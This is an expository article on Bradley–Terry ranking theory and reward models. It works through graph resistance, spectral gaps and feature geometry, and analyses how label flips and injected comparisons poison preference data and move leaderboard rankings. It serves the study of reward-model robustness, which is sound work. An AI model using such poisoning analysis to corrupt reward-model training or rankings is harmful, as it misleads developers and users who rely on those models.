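# From comparison graphs to feature geometry: which vulnerability results carry over to contextual Bradley–Terry models

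## What are comparison graphs and feature-based Bradley–Terry models?

The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of pairwise comparisons into scores. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, Bradley and Terry gave it its standard form in 1952, and statisticians have since used it to rank sports teams and analyse consumer surveys. Developers of language models use it to train reward models, which are networks that score how good a response to a prompt is. Further training can then push the language model towards responses with high scores.

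Much of the theory about where the Bradley–Terry model is fragile concerns fixed lists of items and centers on a graph that records which items were compared with each other. A reward model has no fixed list of items, so whether the graph results still apply to it depends on what replaces the graph. This section therefore starts by defining both versions of the model.

### Scores for a fixed list

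Give every item i a score uᵢ. The model sets the probability that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. A gap of zero between two scores means even odds, and a gap of 1.10 means odds of three to one. Let mᵢⱼ be the number of times i and j met and wᵢⱼ the number of those meetings that i won. If the outcomes are independent once the pairings are fixed, the log-likelihood, as Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, write it in slightly different notation, is

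ℓ(u) = Σ [ wᵢⱼ log σ(uᵢ − uⱼ) + (mᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ) log(1 − σ(uᵢ − uⱼ)) ],

with the sum running over all pairs. The maximum-likelihood fit is the set of scores that makes this sum largest. Only differences of scores appear in it, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing, and the usual convention is to make the scores sum to zero. At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins under the fitted probabilities equals the number of wins it really had.

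Suppose that, among three items A, B and C, A has won three of four meetings with B, B has won two of three with C, and A and C have never met. The best Bradley–Terry fit matches both observed win rates exactly, which puts A above B by log 3 = 1.10 and B above C by log 2 = 0.69. Adding the two gaps puts A above C by 1.79, so the predicted probability that A beats C is 6/7.

Suppose A and C now meet seven times. If A wins six, the fitted scores don't change. If A wins only four, no three scores can reproduce all the observed shares, so the fit is a compromise in which A leads B by 0.54, B leads C by 0.03, and A leads C by 0.57. Changing two results between A and C thus halves the gap between A and B and lowers the fitted chance that A beats B from 75% to 63%, although the record between A and B is the same as before.

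A finite best fit does not always exist. If an item has won every comparison, raising its score always increases the likelihood, so its fitted score grows without bound. Ford proved in 1957 that a finite best fit exists if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result.

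The comparison graph has the items as its nodes and an edge between any two that met, weighted by the number of meetings. Its Laplacian, L, is the matrix with each item's total number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the number of meetings of each pair elsewhere. For the three items above, after the seven meetings of A and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −4 | −7 |
| B | −4 | 7 | −3 |
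| C | −7 | −3 | 10 |

The matrix looks like mere bookkeeping until one multiplies it from both sides by a vector of scores:

uᵀLu = 4(u_A − u_B)² + 3(u_B − u_C)² + 7(u_A − u_C)².

This is the sum of squared score gaps, each weighted by how often that pair met. It is zero when all the scores are equal, which reflects the fact that comparisons cannot detect a shift common to every score. If the graph splits into two disconnected pieces, raising every score in one piece by the same amount is also undetectable and keeps the sum at zero. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, called the spectral gap, is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected.

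### Scores from features

A reward model has to score text that no annotator has judged. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives the version of the model that suits this: there is a score function r(x,y) of the prompt x and the response y, and annotators prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)). Here the name for this is the contextual Bradley–Terry model. Its simplest form is linear,

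r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y),

where φ(x,y) is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and response together, and θ holds one weight per number. In practice φ comes out of a language model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take it to be what remains of a pretrained model after one removes the last layer. The lists are long. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the number of features at 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

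Put the linear score into the likelihood and the individual feature vectors disappear. For a comparison of responses y and y′ to the same prompt,

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = θ·[φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)] = θ·z,

where z is the feature difference. If each z is the winner's features minus the loser's, the log-likelihood is Σ log σ(θ·z), which is ordinary logistic regression on the differences. Whatever the two responses have in common drops out. A feature that describes only the prompt, its topic for instance, is the same for both responses, so its entry in z is zero and no amount of data will reveal its weight. It also follows that one could add any number c(x) to all the rewards of a prompt, with a different number for each prompt, and fit the data equally well. (The argument needs both responses to answer the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues point out that their theory does not require this.)

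The classical model is the special case in which the features of item i are eᵢ, the list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Then θ is the list of scores, and z = eᵢ − eⱼ. The Laplacian is the sum of zzᵀ over all comparisons. With general features, the same sum is the design covariance, Σ, which replaces the Laplacian.

In practice, reward models are neural networks whose last step is usually linear. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common design adds a small linear layer to a language model, which maps its final hidden state to one number. The training loss for a comparison is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), so again only the difference in rewards matters. If the developer trains only the last layer, this is exactly the linear model. If the developer trains the whole network, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the features change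 during training, and so does every z. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of deep reward estimators without assuming a linear form, and the bound tightens when annotators' choice probabilities are far from 50/50.

### Why language-model data need the second version

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, distinguish two uses of the Bradley–Terry formula. The goal of classical Bradley–Terry estimation is to find a separate score for each item. Bradley–Terry regression, which goes back to Springall (1973), instead learns a function from features to scores, and the items in the data are only examples of its inputs. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, make the same distinction and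 classify modern reward models as regression.

Preference data for reward models are too sparse to estimate a separate score for each response, which leaves little choice but to use features. The classical setting suits public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models there, more than 26,000 per model on average. By contrast, the public reward-modeling dataset HH-RLHF has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, by the count of Fang and colleagues. Each response appears only once, so the comparison graph consists of 160,000 separate edges. Connecting 320,000 nodes takes at least 319,999 edges. Estimating that many free scores from random pairings takes more, on the order of N log N comparisons for N items by the lower bound that Sun and colleagues quote, or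 roughly four million here if one ignores constants.

A classical fit to HH-RLHF would therefore fail in two ways. Within each pair, the winner has won every comparison, so the fitted gap in scores is infinite. Between pairs, there are no comparisons, so the data give no information about relative scores. Collecting more responses per prompt solves neither problem. UltraFeedback, another public dataset, has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts, and InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. But the top response in a ranking has beaten all the others, so its fitted score is still infinite. The graph also still has a separate piece for every prompt, although each piece is larger.

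Fang and colleagues conclude that the disconnection does no harm once a shared function supplies the scores. A small made-up example shows how far this holds. Suppose φ has two entries, politeness (0 or 1) and number of citations. Annotators judge four prompts on unrelated subjects. Each prompt has one polite and one curt response with the same number of citations, and the polite one wins on three of the four prompts. The graph is four separate edges with one result each, so the classical model cannot estimate scores from it. In the feature model, all four comparisons have the same difference, z = (1, 0), up to the sign that records the winner. They therefore count as four comparisons of the same two items, and the fitted weight on politeness is log 3 = 1.10, the same number as for A and B above. The model can then compare a polite and a curt answer to a fifth prompt that no annotator has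 seen.

Some of the responses may well have contained citations, but both responses in each comparison had the same number, so the second entry of z is always zero and any weight on citations fits the data equally well. Shared features link the pieces of the graph only along directions in which the two responses in some comparison differed.

*Fisher Random Walk* (2025) uses the name "contextual BTL model" (the L is for Luce) for a different model. That model has a fixed set of n items whose scores vary with the context, and keeps a comparison graph over those items. It suits ranking language models across many kinds of prompt, where the competitors stay the same. In reward modelling, as Liu and colleagues stress, the responses are new each time.

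### False labels, and three questions about a margin

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes two ways of corrupting preference data. A label flip reverses the recorded winner of an existing comparison without changing the dataset's size. Injection adds new comparisons, and the attacker chooses their prompts, responses and labels.

On a graph, a flip reverses one result without changing the edges or the Laplacian, while an injected comparison adds an edge or increases the weight of an existing edge. The feature model has a close parallel. For one comparison, let z be the winner's features minus the loser's. The gradient of the loss −log σ(θ·z) is (p − 1)z, where p = σ(θ·z) is the predicted probability of the recorded result. After a flip the gradient is pz, so it changes by exactly z, whatever θ is. Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding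 identity for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model; there the gradient changes by a fixed multiple of z. An attacker who can only flip labels is therefore limited to the differences already in the data, while one who can inject comparisons can add new differences.

How vulnerable a reward model is depends on its margins, the differences in predicted reward between pairs of responses. Three questions about a margin are easy to confuse: whether the data determine it, how noisy it is, and how far false labels can move it. The politeness example is small enough that we can answer all three.

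A margin is determined if every θ that fits the data equally well gives it the same value. The margin between a polite and a curt response with equal citations is determined. The margin between a response with three citations and an equally polite one with none is undetermined, so its value comes from the starting weights or the penalty in the training procedure. More comparisons of the same sort would not determine it.

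Even when the data determine a margin, its estimate is noisy. The usual large-sample formula gives the politeness weight a standard error of 1/√(np(1−p)), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the win probability. For p = 3/4, the standard error with four comparisons is 1.15, as large as the estimate itself. It falls to 0.12 with 400 comparisons and 0.04 with 4,000.

More data of the same kind shrinks the noise towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the effect of an attacker who flips a fixed share of the labels. With four comparisons, flipping one of the polite response's three wins lowers the margin from 1.10 to zero. With 400 comparisons and the same proportion of wins, one flip lowers it by only 0.01, but 40 flips lower it to 0.62, as do 400 flips in 4,000. None of these flips affects the weight on citations, because none of the differences involves citations. Injected comparisons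 can set that weight, and the data contain no honest comparisons that would counteract them.

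## How does the shape of a comparison graph govern error and manipulation?

For a fixed list of items, the comparison graph largely determines the answers to all three questions about a margin. In a small example, ten items, A to J, form two clusters of five. Within each cluster, every pair has met ten times. Between the clusters, only E and F have met, also ten times, which makes a total of 210 comparisons. Suppose the items are equally good and every pair that has met has split its meetings 5–5, so that all the fitted scores are equal.

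### When the fit is finite

The graph of these ten items is connected, but a finite fit also requires Ford's condition: however the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Only E and F have met across the two clusters, so each must have beaten the other at least once. If E had won all ten meetings, raising every score in the left cluster by the same amount would always increase the likelihood, and all 25 margins between the clusters would be infinite, even if the 200 results inside the clusters were ordinary. If E and F were equally strong, one of them would win all ten with probability only 0.2%, but if E had a 90% chance of winning each meeting, it would win all ten with probability 35%. No finite fit could exist if E and F had met only once.

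One can check Ford's condition only after the results are in. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a condition on the design and the true scores under which a finite maximum-likelihood fit (MLE) is likely. It uses the information matrix, H, which is the Laplacian with each comparison weighted by p(1−p), where p is the win probability. The weight is 1/4 for an even contest and close to zero for a lopsided one, whose result carries little information. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of H is at least 2 log n for n items, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√n. This requirement is conservative, since a finite fit is almost certain in the ten-item design even though the eigenvalue is 0.75 and the threshold is 4.6. It is more useful for long lists. With 10,000 items, the probability of failure is at most 2% when the requirement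 is met.

### From the spectral gap to effective resistance

A finite fit can still be noisy. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the expected squared error, summed over n items whose scores lie in a known bounded range, is at most a constant times n/λ₂, where λ₂ is the graph's spectral gap.

This happens because λ₂ is the smallest value of uᵀLu, the weighted sum of squared score gaps, over all unit-length score vectors u whose entries sum to zero. The vector that attains this minimum is the pattern of scores that the comparisons constrain least. In the ten-item design, that pattern raises one cluster's scores and lowers the other's, and λ₂ is 2.98. Spreading the same 210 comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs would raise λ₂ to 46.7.

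Shah and colleagues also bounded the squared error in the score gap, averaged over the comparisons in the data. With N comparisons, this error is of order n/N, whatever the shape of the graph. So a bad graph does little harm to predictions about the contests it already contains, and mainly harms predictions about pairs such as A and J, who have never met and whose estimated margin depends on a chain of other results.

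*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that bounds of this kind are not sharp in general, and the ten items illustrate why. When contests are even, the large-sample total squared error is four times the sum of 1/λ over the nonzero eigenvalues of L, which comes to 1.96 here. Replacing the sum with n/λ₂ gives 13.4, almost seven times as much, because it treats every direction as if it were as poorly constrained as the worst one, although only one direction in this graph is poorly constrained.

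Effective resistance avoids the problem by dealing with one pair at a time. Replace each comparison with a unit resistor, send one unit of current in at item i and out at item j, and measure the voltage between them. In symbols,

Rᵢⱼ = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ L⁺ (eᵢ − eⱼ),

where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts L on score vectors that sum to zero. The electrical picture makes resistances easy to work out. E and F have ten unit resistors in parallel between them and no other route, so their resistance is 0.10. Two items in the same cluster also have detours through the other three, which brings theirs down to 0.04. The route from A to J runs through E and F, and resistances in series add up: 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.18.

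The link to statistics is exact in large samples. If each comparison has conductance p(1−p) instead of 1, the resistance between two items equals the usual variance of their fitted margin. For even contests that is four times Rᵢⱼ, which gives these standard errors:

| Pair | Resistance | Standard error of the margin | Shift when one E–F label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0 |
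| E and F | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| A and F | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| A and J | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

If the 210 comparisons had been spread evenly, every pair would have a standard error of 0.41. The clustered design therefore barely reduces the error within clusters and doubles it between A and J.

*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves that resistance sets the rate of error for the whole list when every neighboring pair is compared many times. The paper's estimator fits scores to the logarithms of the observed win ratios by least squares. If each neighboring pair is compared k times and counts as a single resistor, the estimator's relative error is of order √(R/k), where R is the average resistance over all pairs. The paper also proves that no method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors and a factor for how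 unequal the items are.

How much the resistance bound improves on an earlier bound by Negahban, Oh and Shah, based on a normalized spectral gap, depends on the graph. On a random graph, both bounds grow at the same slow rate with n. On a barbell graph, which is two complete graphs joined by a line of items, the earlier bound grows as n^3.5 and the resistance bound as √n. On a star graph, where every item is compared only with one common reference item, the earlier bound grows as √n, while the resistance bound is constant up to logarithmic factors.

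These are statements about the list as a whole. In October 2026 Han and colleagues gave a bound for each margin that holds for all pairs at once with high probability:

error in the margin of i and j ≲ √(Rᵢⱼ log n) + (log n)²/λ₂.

The sign ≲ omits a constant that depends on the range of the scores, and λ₂ must grow faster than (log n)². This analysis does not need the further conditions that earlier resistance-based analyses did, such as limits on how unevenly comparisons are distributed across items.

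The first term is the noise specific to the pair. The second comes from the curvature of the logistic function, is the same for every pair, and can be the larger of the two. Suppose two popular items are each compared m times with every one of the other n − 2 items, and there are no other comparisons. Then n − 2 parallel routes connect the two popular items, and the resistance between them, 2/((n−2)m), shrinks as n grows. The spectral gap stays at 2m, so the second term does not shrink. Han and colleagues use this design to show that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. The spectral gap therefore still matters, although resistance determines the leading term.

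They also show when the shape of the graph hardly matters. If each pair is compared at most once and the spectral gap is large, Rᵢⱼ is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ is the number of comparisons that involve item i. In such a graph, the number of comparisons an item has had matters much more than which items it was compared with.

### What one false label does

Flipping one of F's five wins over E changes their record from 5–5 to 6–4 in E's favor. No cycle of comparisons contains the pair E–F, so no other result conflicts with this record, and the fit reproduces it exactly. E now leads F by log(6/4) = 0.41. Because the score differences within each cluster stay the same, all 25 margins between the clusters move by 0.41, including those of the 24 pairs that were never compared. If E had already led 9–1, flipping F's only win would have made the record 10–0 and all 25 margins infinite.

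Flipping a comparison inside a cluster changes the margins much less. Reversing one of B's wins over A changes the margin between them by about 0.16 and every other margin by at most 0.08.

A short derivation explains the difference. A flip between items a and b shifts the gradient by z, here eₐ − e_b. To first order, the scores respond by H⁺(eₐ − e_b), so the margin between any two items i and j moves by

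(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ H⁺ (eₐ − e_b).

Flipping a comparison between a and b shifts the margin between i and j by approximately the voltage between i and j when one unit of current flows from a to b, in a network where each comparison has conductance p(1−p). For the flipped pair, this voltage equals the resistance between a and b, which is also the variance of their margin. For the pair E–F, the variance is 0.40 and the shift is 0.41, a small difference that arises because the approximation is exact only for infinitesimal changes.

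Two facts about circuits that Han and colleagues use in their proofs also apply to attacks. First, the voltage in a circuit is largest between the points where current enters and leaves, so to first order, flipping a comparison shifts the margin of the flipped pair at least as much as any other margin. Second, adding a resistor never increases the resistance between any two points, so at given scores, extra honest comparisons never make a margin easier to shift.

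An attacker may want to promote a whole group of items. The comparisons between the group and everything outside it form an edge cut, and the size of the cut sets the price. At the maximum-likelihood fit, the group's total wins over the rest must equal its expected total. Flips within the group, or among the other items, leave the observed total unchanged. To raise every item in the group by a small amount δ, the attacker must therefore flip about

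δ × (the sum of p(1−p) over the comparisons in the cut)

results across the cut. In the clustered design, ten comparisons cross between the two halves and one flip buys a shift of 0.41. With the comparisons spread evenly, about 117 cross the same split and the same shift costs 12 flips. For a single pair the contrast is weaker, since two or three flips in the even design would move one margin that far. A bottleneck is thus mainly a gift to attackers who want to move groups. A large spectral gap rules bottlenecks out, because at least λ₂ × s(n − s)/n comparisons must cross the boundary of any group of s items.

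### When the true scores are still recoverable

Even one false label shifts the maximum-likelihood fit. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) establishes when it is possible for any method to ignore false labels altogether. The paper removes sampling noise by assuming that each honest pair shows its exact win probability, as it would after unlimited comparisons. An attacker who knows the true scores may then add pairs, delete them or replace their win rates. The true scores remain identifiable if and only if honest pairs outnumber corrupted ones in every cut of the resulting graph. Each compared pair counts once, however many votes it has received.

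In their example, the attacker controls more of a cut. Five items have true strengths in the ratio 7 : 14 : 14 : 14 : 21, where strength is e raised to the score, and seven pairs have been compared. The attacker wants to promote the first two items and alters only the results for the three pairs that connect them to the others. The new win rates fit strengths of 14 : 28 : 8 : 8 : 12 exactly. The weakest item now ranks above the strongest, and every cycle of results is consistent, so the data contain no trace of the change.

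In the ten-item design, a single pair connects the clusters, so the attacker needs to corrupt only that one of the 21 pairs. Capping the share of each item's pairs that can be corrupted doesn't solve this. Agarwal and colleagues describe dense groups with on the order of n² pairs inside them and only on the order of n between them. In that case, even a cap of order 1/n fails to protect the scores, and a much lower cap would allow no corruption at all.

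In random comparison graphs, which have no sparse cuts, capping the corrupted share of each item's pairs does guarantee a unique answer. The threshold is one quarter, because about half of an item's pairs cross an even split of the graph and an attacker needs to corrupt half of those. The answer may still be hard to find in practice, and the efficient algorithm in the same paper tolerates a corrupted share of order log d/log n, where d is the average number of pairs per item and n is the number of items. In sparse graphs, this share shrinks towards zero as n grows.

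Other ranking methods share this weakness with maximum likelihood. HodgeRank fits scores to observed pairwise differences by least squares. RankCentrality uses a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, and scores each item by how much time the walk spends there. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022) formulates targeted attacks on both kinds of method as a discrete optimization problem of choosing which comparisons to insert, delete or flip to manipulate the final ranking. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) study RankCentrality when some voters follow the Bradley–Terry model honestly and others know the true scores and try to spoil the ranking. The paper proposes fast algorithms to counter the dishonest voters.

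At a bottleneck, the three methods give the same result. When HodgeRank is applied to the log-odds of the ten items, least squares matches the E–F pair exactly, at log(6/4) after the flip, because no cycle runs through that pair. In RankCentrality, the walk must cross from E to F as often as from F to E, so the ratio of time spent at the two items is 6 to 4. All three methods shift the clusters by 0.41.

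### What leaderboards show

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes must be removed from public rankings of language models to change the leader. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two closely ranked models, drops the most influential votes and refits the scores. On a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the two had lost to a far weaker model. When 1% of the votes were removed at random instead, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. On MT-Bench, where mostly expert annotators judged answers to 80 prepared questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

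*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to flipped and added votes and applied it to seven datasets. Three flips or five drops changed the leader in the same Arena data, against 46 flips or 92 drops in MT-Bench. Both studies search greedily and verify each success with a full refit, so their counts are enough to change the leader but not necessarily the fewest possible. For example, the earlier study changed the Arena leader with two drops rather than five.

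Changing a ranking takes fewer flips than drops because, as derived above, a flip moves the scores by the effect of a full unit of current. A drop removes only the difference between the recorded result and its predicted probability, which is about half a unit in an even contest. The ratio of drops to flips is exactly two in MT-Bench, in the tennis data and in Vision Arena (50 drops, 25 flips). The much higher ratio in WebDev Arena (179 drops, 12 flips) probably reflects a poor search for drops, since Huang and colleagues needed only 18 there.

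Oyarhoseini and colleagues conclude that the density of the comparison graph is a key determinant of how robust a whole ranking is. A rival explanation is that rankings are fragile where scores are close. In theory, both matter. If the leader is ahead by Δ, an attacker who reverses matches between the top two items needs about Δ/R flips to erase the lead, where R is the resistance between those items in the weighted network. In a well-connected graph with even contests and d comparisons per item, R is about 8/d. The number of flips is then roughly Δd/8, so it rises with both the lead and the number of comparisons per item.

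Turning this around gives a rough estimate of the lead in each dataset from the number of flips that overturned it. It uses the average number of comparisons per item, and five of the datasets have the necessary counts:

| Dataset | Items | Comparisons | Average per item | Drops | Flips | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 64 | 57,477 | 1,796 | 5 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Arena, AI judges | 64 | 49,938 | 1,561 | 9 | 6 | 0.03 |
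| NBA basketball | 50 | 109,892 | 4,396 | 24 | 15 | 0.03 |
| MT-Bench | 6 | 3,355 | 1,118 | 92 | 46 | 0.33 |
| ATP tennis | 10 | 278 | 56 | 6 | 3 | 0.43 |

MT-Bench has fewer comparisons per model than the Arena, so a single flip should move its scores slightly more. Yet it takes fifteen times as many flips to change the top-ranked model in MT-Bench. On these estimates, the top model's lead is about four standard errors in MT-Bench but only a fifth of one in the Arena, where the top two were effectively tied.

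Density explains even less well the *share* of labels an attacker needs to flip, the figure both studies emphasize. With n items there are nd/2 comparisons, so Δd/8 flips are a share of Δ/(4n), and d cancels out. A leaderboard with many entrants and a narrow lead can therefore be overturned by a tiny percentage of its votes, however many it collects. Density doesn't explain the share in the sports data either. The basketball graph has about 90 comparisons per possible pair and the tennis graph about six, yet changing the top basketball team takes 0.01% of the results and changing the top tennis player takes 1.1%.

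An experiment by Huang and colleagues separates the two explanations more directly. They deleted every game played by the Arena's second-placed model and repeated the analysis. Overturning the leader then required dropping 38 games instead of two. When they deleted the games of the second- to fifth-placed models, it required dropping 63. At given scores, deleting games can only raise the resistances among the remaining models. The deleted runner-up had also played more games than any other model, so the model that replaced it in second place had played fewer. If sparse data were the main cause of fragility, the ranking should have become more fragile, but it became more robust because the leader's nearest rival was now further behind.

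The claim about density is based on a different measure, Kendall's τ, which compares two whole rankings. It is 1 when they agree, and each pair of items that swaps order lowers it by 2 divided by the number of pairs. Within 30 flips, τ fell to nearly zero in the tennis data but only to about 0.985 in the Arena. However, 30 flips are 11% of the tennis results and 0.05% of the Arena votes. One swap also lowers τ by 0.044 among ten players but by only 0.001 among 64 models. The drops in τ correspond to about 22 swapped pairs in tennis and 15 in the Arena, so the two datasets differ much less in swapped pairs than in τ.

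The shape of the graph may still influence which votes matter within a dataset. In the Arena data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that the number of times a pair had met did not reliably predict how influential its votes were. Flipping a vote tended to have a large effect in close contests and in matches that connected models with varied sets of opponents. The second pattern is at least consistent with the role of bridges, but they measured it only roughly, using the variance of the opponents each model faced. Neither study computes resistances or cuts, so the leaderboard evidence supports the close-score explanation much better than it tests the bottleneck theory.

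## What takes the place of the graph once items have features?

The graph Laplacian L determines connectivity, the spectral gap, effective resistance and cuts. In the feature model, the design covariance Σ plays the same role, and a short calculation relates the two matrices.

### From L to Σ

Give each of n items a row of d features, and stack the rows into a matrix X. When items i and j meet, the feature difference is

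z = xᵢ − xⱼ = Xᵀ(eᵢ − eⱼ).

Now add up zzᵀ over all comparisons. Xᵀ and X come outside the sum, and what remains inside is the sum of (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, which is the Laplacian. So

Σ = XᵀLX.

With one-hot features, X is the identity matrix and Σ = L. If each comparison has weight p(1−p), the same steps give the information matrix H. *Ranking with Features* (Saha and Rajkumar, 2018) used a matrix of this form, and *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) extends it to models with linear constraints on the weights.

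For a reward model, an item is a prompt together with a response, so the same response to two prompts counts as two items. For HH-RLHF, L has 320,000 rows, while Σ has one row per feature, or 4,096 with LLaMA 7B. Two datasets with quite different graphs can have the same Σ. When they do, and the two items in every comparison are equally likely to win, their fitted weights are equally uncertain in large samples.

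### Which weights the data determine

Let v be a change in the weights θ. Then

vᵀΣv = (Xv)ᵀL(Xv).

The entries of Xv are the changes in the items' scores, so the right-hand side is the sum of squared score gaps over the comparisons. This sum is zero exactly when v changes every score within a connected piece of the graph by the same amount. The data therefore determine θ unless some linear combination of the features is constant within every connected piece, as the number of citations was in the politeness example.

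Li and Xu express the condition as a rank. If the graph has K connected pieces, they add K columns to X, one per piece, with a 1 for each item in that piece and 0 elsewhere. The data determine all d weights if and only if the enlarged matrix has rank d + K. In their example, four items have features (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0). The first item is compared with the second, and the third with the fourth. No chain of comparisons connects the two pairs, so a classical model could not relate them. With features, the differences within the pairs are (1,1) and (1,−1), which point in different directions and so determine both weights. The fourth item's margin over the first is then half the sum of the two observed margins.

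For data in which any pair of items can appear, Bower and Balzano (2020) reach an equivalent condition in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*: the feature differences must span the whole feature space.

If the graph is connected, only combinations of features that are constant across all items remain undetermined. The spectral gap λ₂(L) then gives a numerical guarantee. Let S be the scatter matrix of the features, that is, XᵀX after subtracting each feature's average. Subtracting averages leaves every difference unchanged, and it makes the scores Xv sum to zero. The sum of squared gaps is then at least λ₂(L) times the squared length of Xv, and that squared length is vᵀSv. Hence

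λmin(Σ) ≥ λ₂(L) · λmin(S).

A connected graph with spread-out features is therefore enough. When every pair is compared equally often, the two sides are equal. Bower and Balzano's sample-size bound for uniformly drawn pairs relies on this case.

In other designs the guarantee can be far too low. For the four items above it is zero, because the graph is disconnected, yet both eigenvalues of Σ are 2. It can also be too low when the graph is connected, as with the ten items in two clusters. Suppose their only feature is length, which runs from −2 to 2 within each cluster, and that E and F, the two items that connect the clusters, are equally long. The guarantee is then 2.98 × 20, or about 60, but the actual value of Σ is 1,000, slightly more than the 933 from spreading the 210 comparisons evenly. The bottleneck does no harm here because length varies only within the clusters, where comparisons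 are plentiful. A bottleneck matters only if some combination of features differs across it. If the only feature were cluster membership, for example, Σ would be 10, against about 117 in the even design.

### Resistance and leverage

In large samples, the variance of a fitted margin θ·z is zᵀH⁻¹z. For even contests this is 4zᵀΣ⁻¹z, so zᵀΣ⁻¹z replaces effective resistance. Like effective resistance, zᵀΣ⁻¹z never increases when comparisons are added. Han and colleagues' proof for circuits uses only the fact that an extra comparison never lowers uᵀLu for any u, and the same is true of vᵀΣv for any v.

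The rule that resistances in series add no longer holds when items have features. Suppose length is the only feature and N comparisons have been made between responses whose lengths differ by one unit. The variance factor zᵀΣ⁻¹z is 1/N for a gap of one unit and 4/N for a gap of two. In a graph, a chain of two links with N comparisons each would give 2/N, because the links' errors are independent. In the feature model, the same error in the length weight enters at every step, so standard errors add instead of variances. For a gap of ten units, the factor is 100/N, compared with 10/N for a chain of ten such links. The margin between two responses that differ much more than the training pairs did can therefore be very noisy, even with many training pairs.

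A comparison's leverage is the share of its own fitted value that it determines. Han and colleagues note that the leverage of an edge in a graph equals its conductance times its effective resistance. In the feature model, leverage is p(1−p)·zᵀH⁻¹z, or zᵀΣ⁻¹z when all comparisons carry equal weight. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of quantities that the data determine, which is d in a feature model whose weights are all determined and n − K in a graph with n items and K connected pieces.

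These sums show how much the features pool the data. In the graph for HH-RLHF, n − K is 320,000 − 160,000 = 160,000, which equals the number of comparisons, so each comparison has leverage 1 and depends on no other. With 4,096 features, the average leverage is 4,096/160,000, or 0.026.

A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects the graph. When items have features, its counterpart is a comparison with leverage 1. Removing a comparison with leverage h multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 − h, so the determinant becomes zero exactly when h = 1, which leaves some direction undetermined. In the clustered design, the ten meetings of E and F have leverage 0.1 each and 1 together, because they are the only link between the clusters.

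Collecting more data does not necessarily lower a high leverage. Li and Xu vary their four-item example so that the first pair is compared once and the second pair many times. If the second pair is compared 1,000 times, each of its comparisons has leverage 0.001, but the single comparison of the first pair still has leverage 1.

### Separation

Even if the comparisons determine all the weights θ in principle, the recorded results may leave no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. In a graph, Ford's condition rules this out. In the feature version, each comparison gives a vector z, the winner's features minus the loser's. If some nonzero direction v has v·z ≥ 0 in every comparison, moving θ along v never lowers the predicted probability of any recorded result, so the likelihood has no unique finite maximum. If no such direction exists, moving θ ever farther in any direction drives the probability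 of some recorded result toward zero, and a unique finite maximum exists.

Geometrically, a finite fit requires every hyperplane through the origin to have at least one z strictly on each side. Statisticians call the failure of this condition separation. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, prove a general version of this result for models that combine item scores with features.

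Ford's condition is the special case for one-hot features. If some list of scores agreed with every result, the items with the highest score would form a group that had never lost to an outsider, so it is enough to check groups. General features require checking every direction, which a linear program can do. Li and Xu use such a program in their simulations to detect datasets without a finite fit.

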